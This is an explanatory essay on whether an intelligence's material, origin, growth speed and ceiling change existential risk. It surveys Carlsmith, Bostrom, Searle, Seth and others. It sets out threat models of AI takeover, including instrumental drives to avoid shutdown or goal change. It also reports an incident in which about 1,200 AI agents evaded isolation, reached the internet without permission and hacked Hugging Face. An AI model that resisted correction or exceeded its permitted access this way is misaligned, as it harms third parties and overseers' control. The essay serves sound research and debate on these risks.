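# Does it matter for risk whether an intelligence is artificial or biological, how fast it grows and how far it can go?

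## The question and its terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do the kinds of thinking people do. For about sixty years, some people interested in it have worried that such a machine might outthink its makers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) credits the mathematician I. J. Good with the idea of an "intelligence explosion". Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at all such tasks could design a still better machine, which could do the same again. The modern worry is that this might end with a system far more capable than any human pursuing goals its makers did not intend, and that people could not stop it. Researchers call a system with such goals misaligned.

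If the danger is that something more capable outmatches humanity, a genetic programme that produced people with the same abilities and goals as an artificial intelligence would seem to pose the same problem. Yet most writing on the subject treats the two cases very differently. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, found that talk of a technological "singularity", a break in history caused by vastly superior intelligence, covers two scenarios, both of which end with minds far beyond today's humans. Authors mostly describe the first, in which software overtakes humanity, as a threat, and the second, in which people enhance their own minds, as a triumph.

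In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) starts from the claim that intelligent agency, meaning the pursuit of objectives with the help of a model of the world, is an extremely powerful force that produced Tokyo and the Large Hadron Collider. Carlsmith concludes that building agents much more intelligent than humans is "playing with fire", and adds that the same caution would apply "in similar ways, to new biological agents (human or non-human)".

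People often support this by pointing to chimpanzees, whose fate humans now control, supposedly because humans are cleverer and not because they are stronger. Carlsmith finds the analogy suggestive but imperfect. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled their fate. Culture and technology may explain human dominance better than raw intelligence does. And chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of the process that makes any new mind. Vinding develops the point about culture in *Consciousness* and a companion essay. Humans have symbolic language and technology that accumulates, chimpanzees have neither, and the step from none to some can happen only once. That step also took thousands of years of exchange between brains, so a better brain alone might gain much less than the analogy suggests.

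These are fair objections to how much of an advantage a smarter mind would have. But Vinding's applies equally to a brilliant engineered human and a brilliant program. The remark about steering is different because it concerns how a mind comes to exist, and people may have more control over some of these processes than others.

Carlsmith's contrast between an agent with bad objectives and an ordinary accident still holds. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas such an agent would be, perhaps with more skill than the people trying to contain it.

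### How capable is "superintelligent"?

The usual term for these minds, "superintelligence", also doesn't specify what they are made of. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. He deliberately left the implementation open, so it could be a digital computer, a network of computers or "cultured cortical tissue". He also left open whether it is conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain can, such as hold a real-time conversation.

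Vinding disputes the part about consciousness. He argues that wisdom includes wisdom about ethics, and that an unconscious system would not know what suffering is, so it could not surpass the best humans in practically every field. He may be right, but then some systems that don't meet the definition would still be very dangerous. Carlsmith worries about abilities that bring power, such as scientific research, military and political strategy, engineering and persuasion, and it is much less obvious that a system needs to know what pain feels like to excel at those.

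In *From AGI to ASI*, a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define superintelligence much more demandingly than Bostrom did. They use AGI, artificial general intelligence, for a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. ASI, artificial superintelligence, must outperform large groups of human experts in virtually every domain of human activity. For comparison, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI should reliably do better in perhaps a tenth of the time. By their definition, a single ASI can consist of millions of copies working in parallel. A mind that outperformed every individual human would therefore be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition but could still fall far short of ASI.

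Although both names include the word "artificial", the measure behind them considers only performance. Genewein and colleagues use the Legg-Hutter score as a reference point. This theoretical measure of intelligence is an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. AIXI, a mathematical agent that real computers can approximate but not run, gets the highest possible score by definition. The score doesn't depend on what the agent is made of, so an enhanced human could in principle take the same tests.

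### Substrate and origin

Capability is how well a system achieves goals across many kinds of task, and "intelligence" can be read as a synonym. Carlsmith prefers to speak of a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, while Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The difference matters little for risk, since these abilities are alarming only because they help a system achieve its goals.

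The word "artificial" is more troublesome because it combines two properties. Substrate is the physical stuff a mind runs on, such as neurons or digital chips. Origin is the process that produced the mind and its goals, such as evolution and upbringing, or training on data. Today's AI systems are digital and trained, while people are biological and evolved, so the two properties are easy to mistake for one unless we consider mixed cases.

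A brain emulation is a mind of biological origin running on digital hardware. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* defines it as a computational model that aims to match a brain's components and internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. Max Schons, who led that report, explains in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that an emulation must reproduce the architecture behind the behaviour. A language model reproduces only some of the behaviour. A faithful emulation of a person would get its wiring, and presumably its wishes, from a human life, even though it would run on the same chips as a chatbot.

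So far the work is at the level of insects. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system that Google made with the research institute HHMI Janelia and other partners. Engineers soon had a model of its about 166,000 neurons playing the 1993 shooting game Doom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. This is still far from emulating a fly, let alone a person, because the map supplies only the wiring, and an emulation also requires recordings of brain activity and a working digital model of the brain's dynamics.

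In the reverse case, a biological substrate learns a task through training. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* describes how the Australian company Cortical Labs grew 200,000 living human neurons on a chip, and how the neurons learned to play the game. The company's training method rests on a theory that neural systems act to make their surroundings predictable. The cells receive random noise after a wrong move and an orderly signal after a right one, so they learn to avoid the moves that bring noise. In 2022 the company reported that neurons had learned the much simpler game Pong this way within minutes. The cells are a product of evolution, but their tendency to play Pong came from the feedback.

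It is unclear how much the neurons contribute to playing Doom. The independent researcher Sean Cole paired them with a standard learning algorithm, and the pair outperformed the algorithm alone, which suggests that the cells contribute. But Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, notes that Cole warns in his own documentation that the decoder, the software that turns neural activity into moves, may be learning to play without relying on the cells. The culture is an adequate example of the category, but it is weak evidence that trained tissue could become very capable.

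| | Origin: evolution and upbringing | Origin: training |
|---|---|---|
| **Substrate: neurons** | A human, enhanced or not | A neuron culture that learns a game |
| **Substrate: digital chips** | A brain emulation | A language model |

### Speed and limits

A mind's capability may also change, and how fast it changes is a separate matter from how far. The growth rate is the rise in capability per unit of time. Forecasters often call the later stretch of it "takeoff". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the bands that Bostrom proposed in 2014 for the time from human-level to superintelligent AI: decades to centuries is slow, months to years is moderate, and minutes to days is fast. (A takeoff of several weeks falls between the bands.)

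Generation time is a narrower term, meaning the time one cycle takes in a process where each system helps to build a better one. Ord borrows it from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. In a human population, it is the average age of parents when their children are born. For AI, it might be the time needed to design and train a successor, which is often months or years, though some improvements, such as changes to the software around a model, take less time.

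Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time, which is how long capability takes to double. Ord compares a loop that takes one second and doubles its input with a loop that takes two seconds and quadruples it. Both have a doubling time of one second, but the second loop has twice the generation time, and generation time limits how explosive growth can become.

The ceiling is the level at which capability stops rising, or rises too slowly to matter. In chess it may not be far above the best human play. Vinding cites estimates that the best possible player would be rated around 3600. The human record is 2882, much closer to that than to a beginner's rating of about 300. But chess is a single closed game, and Genewein and colleagues hold that nobody can yet reliably forecast the ceiling for capability in general. A mind may rise quickly to a low ceiling or slowly to a high one, so its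 speed of growth and its ceiling have to be considered separately.

### The argument for catastrophe

Carlsmith sets out the case for concern about AI in six premises. In 2021 he put the chance that all of them come true by 2070 at about 5 percent, and a year later at more than 10 percent. Some of his premises are about AI as a project, such as whether the systems will be affordable by that date and whether anyone will have strong reasons to build them. Without those, and without the references to AI, the reasoning comes down to four steps:

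1. Some mind becomes far more capable than people at the tasks that bring power, and it makes and carries out plans.
2. Its goals can come apart from human goals, and in this case they do.
3. Power is useful for most goals, so the mind tries to gain power over people and keep it.
4. People fail to correct the problem before the mind is too powerful to stop.

If all four hold, humanity permanently loses control of its future. Carlsmith states as a separate premise that this loss would be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

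The second step relies on the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in 2012. The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. This is because a search for good plans works the same way whatever the plans are for. A brilliant planner could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to have complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

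One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would see that counting sand is pointless, or that harming people is wrong. Bostrom replies that he uses "intelligence" to mean only skill in choosing means to ends, and that a mind could have this skill in full while lacking whatever else moral insight requires. Some philosophers remain unconvinced, and Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis.

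Even if the thesis is true, it establishes only half of the second step. It is a claim about which combinations are possible, and a mind whose goals could differ from ours may still have goals much like ours. Whether they are likely to differ depends on how that kind of mind acquires its goals, which is a question about origin.

The third step rests on the instrumental convergence thesis, also Bostrom's. Some intermediate aims help with a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent has reason to prevent its own destruction and any change to its goal, because either would stop it from advancing that goal. Genewein and colleagues add acquiring energy and computing hardware to these aims. An agent can pursue them without having anything like an appetite for them. Bostrom remarks that nobody would say a typical person has a drive to fill out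 tax returns, yet most people do so to avoid trouble that would interfere with everything else they want.

None of the four premises mentions substrate. Bostrom's paper is about artificial agents, and its abstract limits the orthogonality thesis to "possible artificial intellects", but his formal statement of the thesis covers "possible agents" of any kind. The whole argument still makes sense if the agent is a genetically engineered strategist.

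Substrate may still affect whether a premise is true. Carlsmith notes that computers can exceed brains in speed, size, available energy and memory, which makes a huge gap in ability easier to imagine for artificial agents. This bears on the first premise. Ord expects AI that improves AI to speed up capabilities relative to safety research and to society's ability to respond, which bears on the fourth. Substrate also affects the third premise because, as Bostrom observes, a program that can move between machines and copy itself has little reason to protect any particular body and relatively more reason to protect its goals.

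### Three minds

To isolate how a mind's material or history affects risk, we need to compare minds with the same capability, growth rate and ceiling. Three such minds could be an AI that got its abilities and goals from training, a faithful emulation of a human brain, and a living human whose intelligence has been raised by, say, genetic engineering. The question is what difference in danger remains between them. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation), Bostrom discusses all three as routes towards superintelligence, though he expects crude emulations with distorted, roughly human minds to come before faithful ones.

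The emulation lets us separate the effects of origin and substrate. It runs on chips, like the trained AI, and has a human origin, like the enhanced person. If the AI is more dangerous than the emulation, origin must be responsible, and if the emulation is more dangerous than the enhanced person, substrate must be. Most people have in mind a comparison between an AI and a human, which changes both at once and so cannot show which is responsible.

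Any danger that disappears when the three quantities are equal was due to those quantities. How capable each kind of mind can become, and how fast, is then a factual question. This reasoning holds even if the equal conditions are unrealistic. Human generations take decades, and there may be no physical way for an enhanced person to improve as fast as software.

It is harder to decide what counts as capability. Genewein and colleagues treat millions of cooperating copies as one system, so their definition already includes the ability to copy oneself. If the three minds are equally capable in this sense, copying gives none of them an extra advantage. Bostrom's 1998 definition compares one intellect with one brain, so it leaves copying out. Minds that are equal by his definition still differ, because anyone with enough hardware can copy the AI or the emulation, memories included, but nobody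 can copy the enhanced human that way.

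## Does it matter in itself what a mind is made of?

The argument that material makes no difference to danger has three premises:

1. How dangerous a mind is depends on what it can do and what it aims at.
2. Both of these depend on its functional organisation, meaning how its parts respond to the world and to one another.
3. Different materials can have the same functional organisation.

If all three premises hold, a mind on chips and a mind of neurons with the same organisation are equally dangerous. The first premise follows closely from the four steps towards catastrophe, because the only features of a mind they mention are its abilities and goals. The other two come from a long philosophical dispute, mostly about consciousness, meaning whether it feels like anything to be a given system. Few people in that dispute were thinking about danger, so only some of what they argue about applies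 to risk.

### Pain, hunger and the octopus

The second premise is a form of functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, not by what it is made of. Putnam (1975) gave a classic version in *The nature of mental states*. He proposed that pain is a state of the whole organism's organisation, rather than a physical and chemical state of the brain, and he described this state using a device from the theory of computing.

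A probabilistic automaton is a system with a set of states and a table of rules. For every state the system could be in, and every combination of sensory inputs it could receive, the table gives two sets of probabilities:

P(next state | current state, input) and P(movement | current state, input).

Two systems with the same table have the same functional organisation. The table identifies each state only by its links to other states, inputs and movements, so anything physical with the right links can serve as that state.

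Putnam thought that only some machine tables are enough for pain. A creature capable of pain must, in his view, have something like a preference function, which ranks outcomes, and something like an inductive logic, which lets it learn from experience. It would also need sensors that normally signal damage, and it would be in pain when they sent it inputs that rank very low in its preferences. The preferences and the learning matter more for risk than the pain does. Danger depends on what a mind aims at and what it can do. A preference function is roughly the first, and learning accounts for much of the second, so Putnam's idea of organisation already includes both.

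Putnam used the octopus to argue against the brain-state view. That view requires a single physical-chemical state that occurs in every creature in pain, whether mammal, reptile, mollusc or alien, and never in a creature that can't feel pain. It requires the same for every other mental state. If hunger in an octopus involves different chemistry from hunger in a mammal, the view fails, and Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that we could find such a case. Philosophers use the term "multiple realisability" for the idea that physically different systems can have the same mental state. Putnam admitted that the eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately into almost the same structure. Evolution might conceivably have produced the same chemistry for pain everywhere too, but he considered that an ambitious hypothesis.

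An octopus still has neurons, so the example only partly supports the claim that a mind could be made of silicon. Paul and Patricia Churchland added to the case in Scientific American in 1990, citing results in the theory of computing which imply that a standard digital computer can compute any rule-governed function from inputs to outputs, given the right program and enough memory and time. The condition about time matters a great deal for risk. A program that needs a billion years to choose its next move is harmless, however well it chooses, and proving that a function is computable doesn't establish whether anyone can compute it quickly or cheaply.

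### One neuron at a time

Chalmers (1995) argues in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* that silicon would be enough even for conscious experience. He defends the principle of organisational invariance, under which two systems have the same experiences if they have the same organisation, described finely enough to determine how they would behave.

Suppose this is false, and a silicon duplicate of Chalmers, which he calls Robot, feels nothing. We can get from Chalmers to Robot in small steps. First we replace one neuron with a chip that does the same local job, using tiny transducers to convert the brain's chemical and electrical signals into digital ones and back. Then we replace the neuron next to it and remove the transducers between the two chips. We continue until no neurons are left. Behaviour never changes, because each chip sends the same signals its neuron would have sent.

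If Robot isn't conscious, experience must stop at some point as the neurons are replaced. It might vanish all at once, but then swapping a single neuron back and forth would switch a whole field of experience on and off, and no known fundamental law works so abruptly. It might instead fade. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway through the process and watching a basketball game. Joe raves about the bright red and yellow uniforms but experiences a tepid pink. He is rational and paying attention, yet wrong about everything he feels. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes Robot must be conscious, though he doesn't claim to have proved it. The philosopher Ned Block objects that the argument begs the question, because if experience does depend on material, Joe's experience would change and he needn't notice.

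The danger is the same whoever is right about Joe, because Chalmers stipulates that behaviour doesn't change at any stage. Robot would plan and persuade as well as the original, and pursue the same ends, whether or not it felt anything.

It does matter whether chips could do the neurons' job at all. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle of organisational invariance could hold even if they can't, because the laws of nature might allow only neurons and similar cells to have the organisation that consciousness requires. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks something like this is probably true. Nitric oxide, which many neurons use for signalling, drifts freely through cell membranes, so a silicon brain would have to detect it, or a simulated version of it, in an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire to protect themselves from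 harmful by-products of their own metabolism. Seth argues that copying those neurons perfectly would require a silicon metabolism.

These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could build Robot. But a machine could be dangerous without copying a brain, as long as it had some other organisation that suited chips and made it as capable. A pocket calculator, for example, adds without anything resembling a neuron. The third premise is therefore stronger than the conclusion about capability requires.

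If we weaken it, however, we can no longer infer that two equally capable minds are equally dangerous, because minds with different organisations may want different things. We would have to find out where each mind's goals came from.

### Would a machine really want anything?

The philosopher John Searle denies that organisation gives a system real aims. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing and rules in English. He knows no Chinese and recognises the symbols only by their shapes, but the rules tell him which ones to hand out in response to others. Eventually his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. He argues that a computer running a program does nothing more than this, and concludes that no program is sufficient for understanding. In his view, brains understand because of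 their causal powers, and a machine would need equivalent powers to do the same. In *The Problem of Consciousness*, he describes conscious states as higher-level features of the brain caused by lower-level neurobiological processes, a position he calls biological naturalism.

The usual reply is that Searle is just one part of the system, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise all the rules and do the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. People still argue about this. For risk, though, the important point is Searle's concession at the outset that the room's answers are as good as anyone's.

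In 2014 Searle applied the argument to superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) quotes him at length. He said that superintelligent computers rising up on their own are not a real danger, because they have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He argued that malice has to be real for us to worry about it, and that it can't be real without consciousness.

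Häggström, in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, accepts the Chinese room for the sake of argument and shows that it doesn't rule out an uprising. A "z-desire" is whatever plays the role of a desire in an unconscious machine. A chess program that tunes itself by playing against itself may come to value positions with both rooks on the c-file, although no programmer told it to. It then has a z-desire to put its rooks there and acts on it, and its human opponent loses just as badly as if the desire were real. Häggström sees no reason why a much more capable machine couldn't form a z-desire to get rid of humanity in the same way.

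The argument for catastrophe doesn't require malice, so it can stand even if Searle is right that such a machine couldn't be malicious. MIRI gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 when its faulty software made millions of trades in forty-five minutes. The loss didn't depend on whether the software wanted anything.

### The case for life

Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2025 with replies from other researchers, uses Searle's term "biological naturalism" a little differently. Seth means the claim that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He opposes computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computation is enough for consciousness.

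Part of Seth's case is that brains don't divide into software and hardware. A program gives the same result on any suitable computer because engineers designed computers that way. In a brain, activity alters the wiring, chemicals diffuse between cells, and every neuron also has to keep itself alive. There is no obvious reason why evolution would have kept the brain's function separable from its tissue, and separation takes energy, which a computer has to spend to make sure that its ones stay ones and its zeros stay zeros. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, an essay from January 2026, he adds that an algorithm is the same whether a step takes a microsecond or a million years, whereas a living brain has to act continuously to stave off decay.

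The rest of Seth's case is about what experience is for. On the theory he favours, we perceive the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals, and the brain improves this guess by reducing its prediction errors. It also makes guesses about the inside of the body, mainly to keep things like blood pressure within safe limits, and he thinks that emotions and moods may depend on these. This kind of regulation extends down to single cells, which constantly rebuild the material they are made of. He concludes that experience has its roots in staying alive, and that there is no level at which we could separate the computation from the living matter. He doesn't claim that experience requires carbon, and he accepts that he may be entirely wrong.

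Several of the replies point to a gap in Seth's argument. According to *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a critical review, Leonard Dung reduces the argument to two claims, that only living systems can have a certain feature and that consciousness requires it. Dung and the reviewer both think Seth gives no good reason to believe the second. Matthias Michel points out that sponges, bacteria and yeast also regulate themselves, and that people keep breathing and digesting under general anaesthetic.

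In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner doubts the other claim. Engineers already build AI systems that use predictive processing and chips that run in continuous time, so many of the features Seth lists may be unique to life only for now. A biological naturalist then has to either call some future machines alive or keep switching to features that engineers haven't built yet.

None of this has much to do with danger so far. Seth defines intelligence by what a system does, and consciousness by what it is like to be that system. A computer that simulates a rainstorm doesn't make anything wet, and he thinks a simulated brain might similarly fail to be conscious. But computers do play chess, or at least a version of it, and he accepts that a sufficiently accurate simulation of intelligence may count as the real thing. The same goes for most of what makes a mind dangerous. A simulated plan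 for breaking into a bank's computers is still a plan, and it will work as well as one that a person thought of.

Only around a third of respondents to a 2020 survey of philosophers endorsed functionalism, according to the review of Seth's article. But many functionalists about other parts of the mind aren't functionalists about consciousness, and the argument about danger only requires functionalism to be true of abilities and whatever steers behaviour. Someone could accept that and still reject functionalism about experiences of pain and colour.

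### What computers might be unable to do

Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, distinguishes two "flavors" of biological naturalism. Only one of them would affect risk. According to the other, a computer could match a conscious animal in its behaviour and all its main cognitive abilities and still feel nothing, because it is made of the wrong stuff. This wouldn't make computers any safer, since they could still have those abilities.

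On another view, computers can't match animals, because something about living matter, such as metabolism, provides an ability that consciousness requires and that ordinary computers will never have. If that were true, it would limit what computers can do and might make them less dangerous.

Schwitzgebel thinks anyone who holds this view has to show both that some particular ability is necessary for consciousness and that ordinary computers couldn't realistically acquire it. Both are hard to show. The leading scientific candidates include monitoring one's own mental states and integrating large amounts of information, and it looks as if computers could do these. And if frogs are conscious, the view implies that no ordinary computer could ever do everything a frog can. Schwitzgebel grants that computers aren't particularly good at moving around a complicated world in real time, but they have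 been improving, and he knows of no argument that they can't, in principle, reach a frog's level.

Defenders of this view would also have to show that the missing ability brings power before they could draw a conclusion about risk. If frogs have this ability, it clearly isn't sufficient for power, because frogs pose no threat to human control of the future. It may not be necessary either, since a computer that lacked it but was superb at research, strategy and persuasion would still be a serious problem.

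Seth considers the possibility that some forms of intelligence need living tissue and computers might never simulate them well enough. He cites the biologist Michael Levin, whose group has got amphibian cells and human windpipe cells to assemble themselves into small structures that behave in ways nobody would expect from the cells' usual role or evolutionary history. This is decent evidence that living material can do more than biologists assumed, but not that chips can't do the same things by other means. Seth himself presents the idea that intelligence may need living tissue as the more provocative one.

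### Consciousness and intelligence as separate scales

If danger depends on capability, and capability is separate from consciousness, it should be possible to increase either one without the other. In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (2025, revised May 2026), VanRullen plots intelligence and consciousness on separate axes. He argues that, to a first approximation, the risk of human extinction rises with intelligence and doesn't depend on consciousness. He imagines a magic wand that makes an existing AI conscious and changes nothing else about it. The AI would be exactly as intelligent as before, and it is hard to see why making it conscious should lead to doomsday.

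He also quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In it, you are given a program and asked whether it threatens humanity. You analyse the code and find that running it will destroy the human race. Then you learn that it will also create a conscious mind. Russell argues that this shouldn't change your prediction at all.

The example works because you have already analysed the code and know what will happen. Nobody can do that reliably with real AI systems. Learning that a system is conscious could then help us predict its behaviour, provided that conscious systems tend to behave differently from unconscious ones. VanRullen discusses two ways they might.

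Consciousness might make an AI safer. Sharing another being's feelings presumably requires having feelings, so a conscious AI might be more reluctant to hurt people. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano has called computers without this capacity sociopaths. VanRullen knows of at least two companies that aim to promote artificial consciousness partly to reduce existential risk.

The most obvious problem is that humans are conscious, yet VanRullen notes that existential threats have so far come mainly from humans, through things like nuclear weapons. Human sociopaths are conscious too, so they must be missing something else. In the passage VanRullen quotes, Graziano asks for the ability to attribute consciousness to others, which is a skill that an unconscious system might have.

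Häggström's reply to Searle also applies to compassion. If an unconscious z-desire to harm people is as dangerous as a real one, then an unconscious disposition to spare them should protect them as well as real compassion would. The claim that feelings affect behaviour in ways nothing else can amounts to saying that computers lack some ability, and it needs its own evidence. Consciousness could also increase the risk. Seth warns that a conscious AI might have interests and values of its own beyond those its designers gave it, which would make it harder to align.

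**Conscious supremacy.** Consciousness might instead be necessary for high capability. VanRullen calls this "conscious supremacy", a phrase he borrows from Ken Mogi, who compared it to the advantage quantum computers have over ordinary ones on certain tasks. Researchers have linked consciousness to general reasoning, forming concepts, knowing how reliable one's own thoughts are, and connecting symbols with things in the world. If these abilities depend on consciousness, scaling up unconscious systems will eventually stop making them more capable, and companies racing for more capable AI will end up building conscious AI, whether or not they mean to. Consciousness and danger would then increase together, but the danger would still come from capability.

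The claim that high capability requires consciousness would make material important only if consciousness also requires life, as Seth's view holds. In that case, no ordinary computer could become highly capable, and only living minds could pose this kind of threat. Both claims have serious defenders, but together they are hard to reconcile with what computers have done. By December 2026 digital systems had settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The two claims can't both be true of these abilities. If the systems are conscious, consciousness doesn't require life, and if they aren't, at least this much reasoning doesn't require consciousness.

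The same record makes it difficult to accept VanRullen's placement of current AI relatively low on both axes of his graph. He says that today's systems, if made conscious, would have the intelligence of a cockroach or a mouse, or possibly a parrot, though he admits that this underrates the mouse. He argues that AI systems generalise poorly beyond what they were trained on, and do well on tests because their training now covers so much. That may accurately describe how they fail, but a system that is the first to prove a theorem can't have been trained on the proof. A system that generalises poorly to other fields can also still defeat its opponents in the field where it does well.

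Mathematics and programming are also unusually good subjects for AI, because a computer can often check the answer. Success in them doesn't show that chips can support every ability that matters for power, such as running a long political campaign or managing a laboratory full of people. But because of that success, anyone who thinks silicon can't support high capability now has to name an ability that living tissue has and chips lack, and explain why enormous skill at reasoning can't make up for it.

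### When material alone would change the risk

If somebody did find such an ability, computers would have a lower ceiling than brains, or would need far longer to do the same work, and would be less dangerous for that reason. This would be an important discovery, but the difference would be one of capability.

If two minds have the same capability, growth rate and upper limit, what they are made of can affect risk only by changing what they want or how others treat them.

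What a mind is made of could change what it wants if some of our motives depend on having a living body. Seth's account makes this a reasonable worry. If emotions come partly from regulating a heart and a gut, an emulation that leaves out the body, or models it crudely, might have the history and plans of the person it copies but not the same affections and inhibitions. This would make the emulation more dangerous only if the lost feelings were mostly ones that restrain people, and bodies also give us hunger, fear and rage. A better model of the body should fix the problem even if the simulated heart produces no conscious feeling, because it only has to influence the simulated brain in the right way. The danger would therefore come from a poor copy, and the use of chips would matter only if it made a good copy impossible.

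Seth points out in his 2026 essay that if we give AI systems rights, we may not be able to turn them off, even when they act against our interests. That would weaken one of the main safeguards against a misaligned system. Whether a system gets this protection depends on what people believe about it, so one that only seemed conscious could get it too. An enhanced human has the protection from the start, since nobody is entitled to kill a person for being too intelligent, so the biological mind would be harder to stop in this respect.

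## What digital hardware lets a mind do

A mind running on a computer would be easy to copy, or to stop for a week and restart, and nobody can do either with a living brain. So even if the material a mind is made of is irrelevant in itself, it may matter because of what it lets people do with the mind and what it lets the mind do with itself.

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, lists these differences. The list covers both artificial general intelligence and "uploads" (brain emulations), so most of it is about running on a computer, whatever the mind's origin. Genewein and colleagues give a current list and add that the advantages grow as computers become more powerful, so the gap between digital minds and humans should keep widening.

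| | Sotala | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Faster serial and parallel processing | Faster processing, input and output |
| **Memory** | Room to consider more things at once | Larger working memory, and the capacity to memorise much of the internet |
| **Copying** | Copies of whole minds, which may cooperate perfectly | Exact copies, memories included, with backup and restore |
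| **Sharing** | Transfer of skills, better communication | Sharing of experiences and even raw learning signals |
| **Hardware** | Upgrades to better computers | Moves between computers, possibly while running |
| **Self-editing** | Better algorithms, new mental modules, altered motives | Not on the list |
| **Errors** | Freedom from human biases | Not on the list |

Genewein and colleagues do discuss self-improvement, but as a route to superintelligence and not as one of these advantages.

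### Speed

Serial speed is how quickly a mind can take steps that have to follow one another. Sotala points out that a mind that runs just 10 percent faster gains more than an extra month of thinking time every year.

Computer chips run millions of times faster than neurons. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reports that a neuron in the mammalian cortex typically fires a few times per second. Some nerve cells can time a signal to within a millisecond, so a generous estimate for a neuron is a thousand steps per second. A chip goes through a few billion cycles per second.

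A brain has roughly 100 billion neurons working at once, and a chip needs an enormous number of cycles to do a comparable amount of work, so a digital mind wouldn't necessarily think millions of times faster. Language models give a better idea of the difference. They produce text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that a model produces about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher an eight-hour day. At 100 tokens per second, this would take the model about 83 minutes. It would have a big advantage, working roughly six times as fast as the researcher, ignoring any time it spends waiting for experiments.

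Extra hardware doesn't always buy speed, either. Amdahl's law, which Sotala cites, gives the speed-up from using n processors instead of one:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n),

where f is the fraction of the work that can run in parallel. If f is 0.95, even a million processors make the work go less than twenty times faster, because the other 5 percent still has to happen in order. In practice, people with more processors often take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner, and the part that has to happen in order tends not to grow with the problem.

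A mind with more processors might be able to consider more things at once. Zheng and Meister note that people can pursue only one train of thought at a time, and that even chess grandmasters go through candidate moves one by one. A person's immediate memory holds about seven chunks of information, according to a review by Xie and Alanwar (2026), *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* Today's language models can take in several books in seconds. Sotala suggests that a mind that can consider more at once might also be more intelligent in general, since brain size seems to correlate with intelligence among humans.

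### Copies

Producing a working adult takes nine months of pregnancy and two or three decades of upbringing and education, and Sotala cites an estimate that raising a child in the United States costs more than $200,000. Copying a digital mind takes about as long as copying a file, and after that the only cost is the hardware to run it. The copy also has the original's memories, so a copy of an emulated surgeon would not need to go through medical school again, as a human clone would.

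Copies might also cooperate unusually well. Large groups of people often fail to achieve shared goals because each member gains by leaving the work to others. Sotala argues that copies could have identical goals and no interest in their own survival, and so have no reason to shirk. An emulated person might even accept deletion as long as other copies carried on. But this depends on the mind, and Sotala concedes that emulations may cooperate no better than people.

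Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got access to the internet without permission, and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information. This suggests that large numbers of agents can find ways to work together even when their makers meant to keep them apart, though their coordination here fell well short of perfect cooperation.

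Copies also share the original's blind spots. Chan and colleagues warn that additional researchers may duplicate each other's work, and a thousand copies of one researcher seem especially likely to have the same ideas. Copies share bad goals too, so if one is willing to join a conspiracy, the rest probably are. Human conspirators, by contrast, have to recruit people who may refuse or inform on them.

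### Mortal and immortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the most important advantage is how copies learn from one another. His *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* starts from a choice about how to build computers.

Engineers build digital computers so that every machine follows the same instructions in exactly the same way. This takes a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing, but it makes the software separate from the hardware. What a neural network has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. Anyone who has those numbers can run the same network on another machine. Hinton calls this kind of computation immortal because the network can outlive any computer it runs on.

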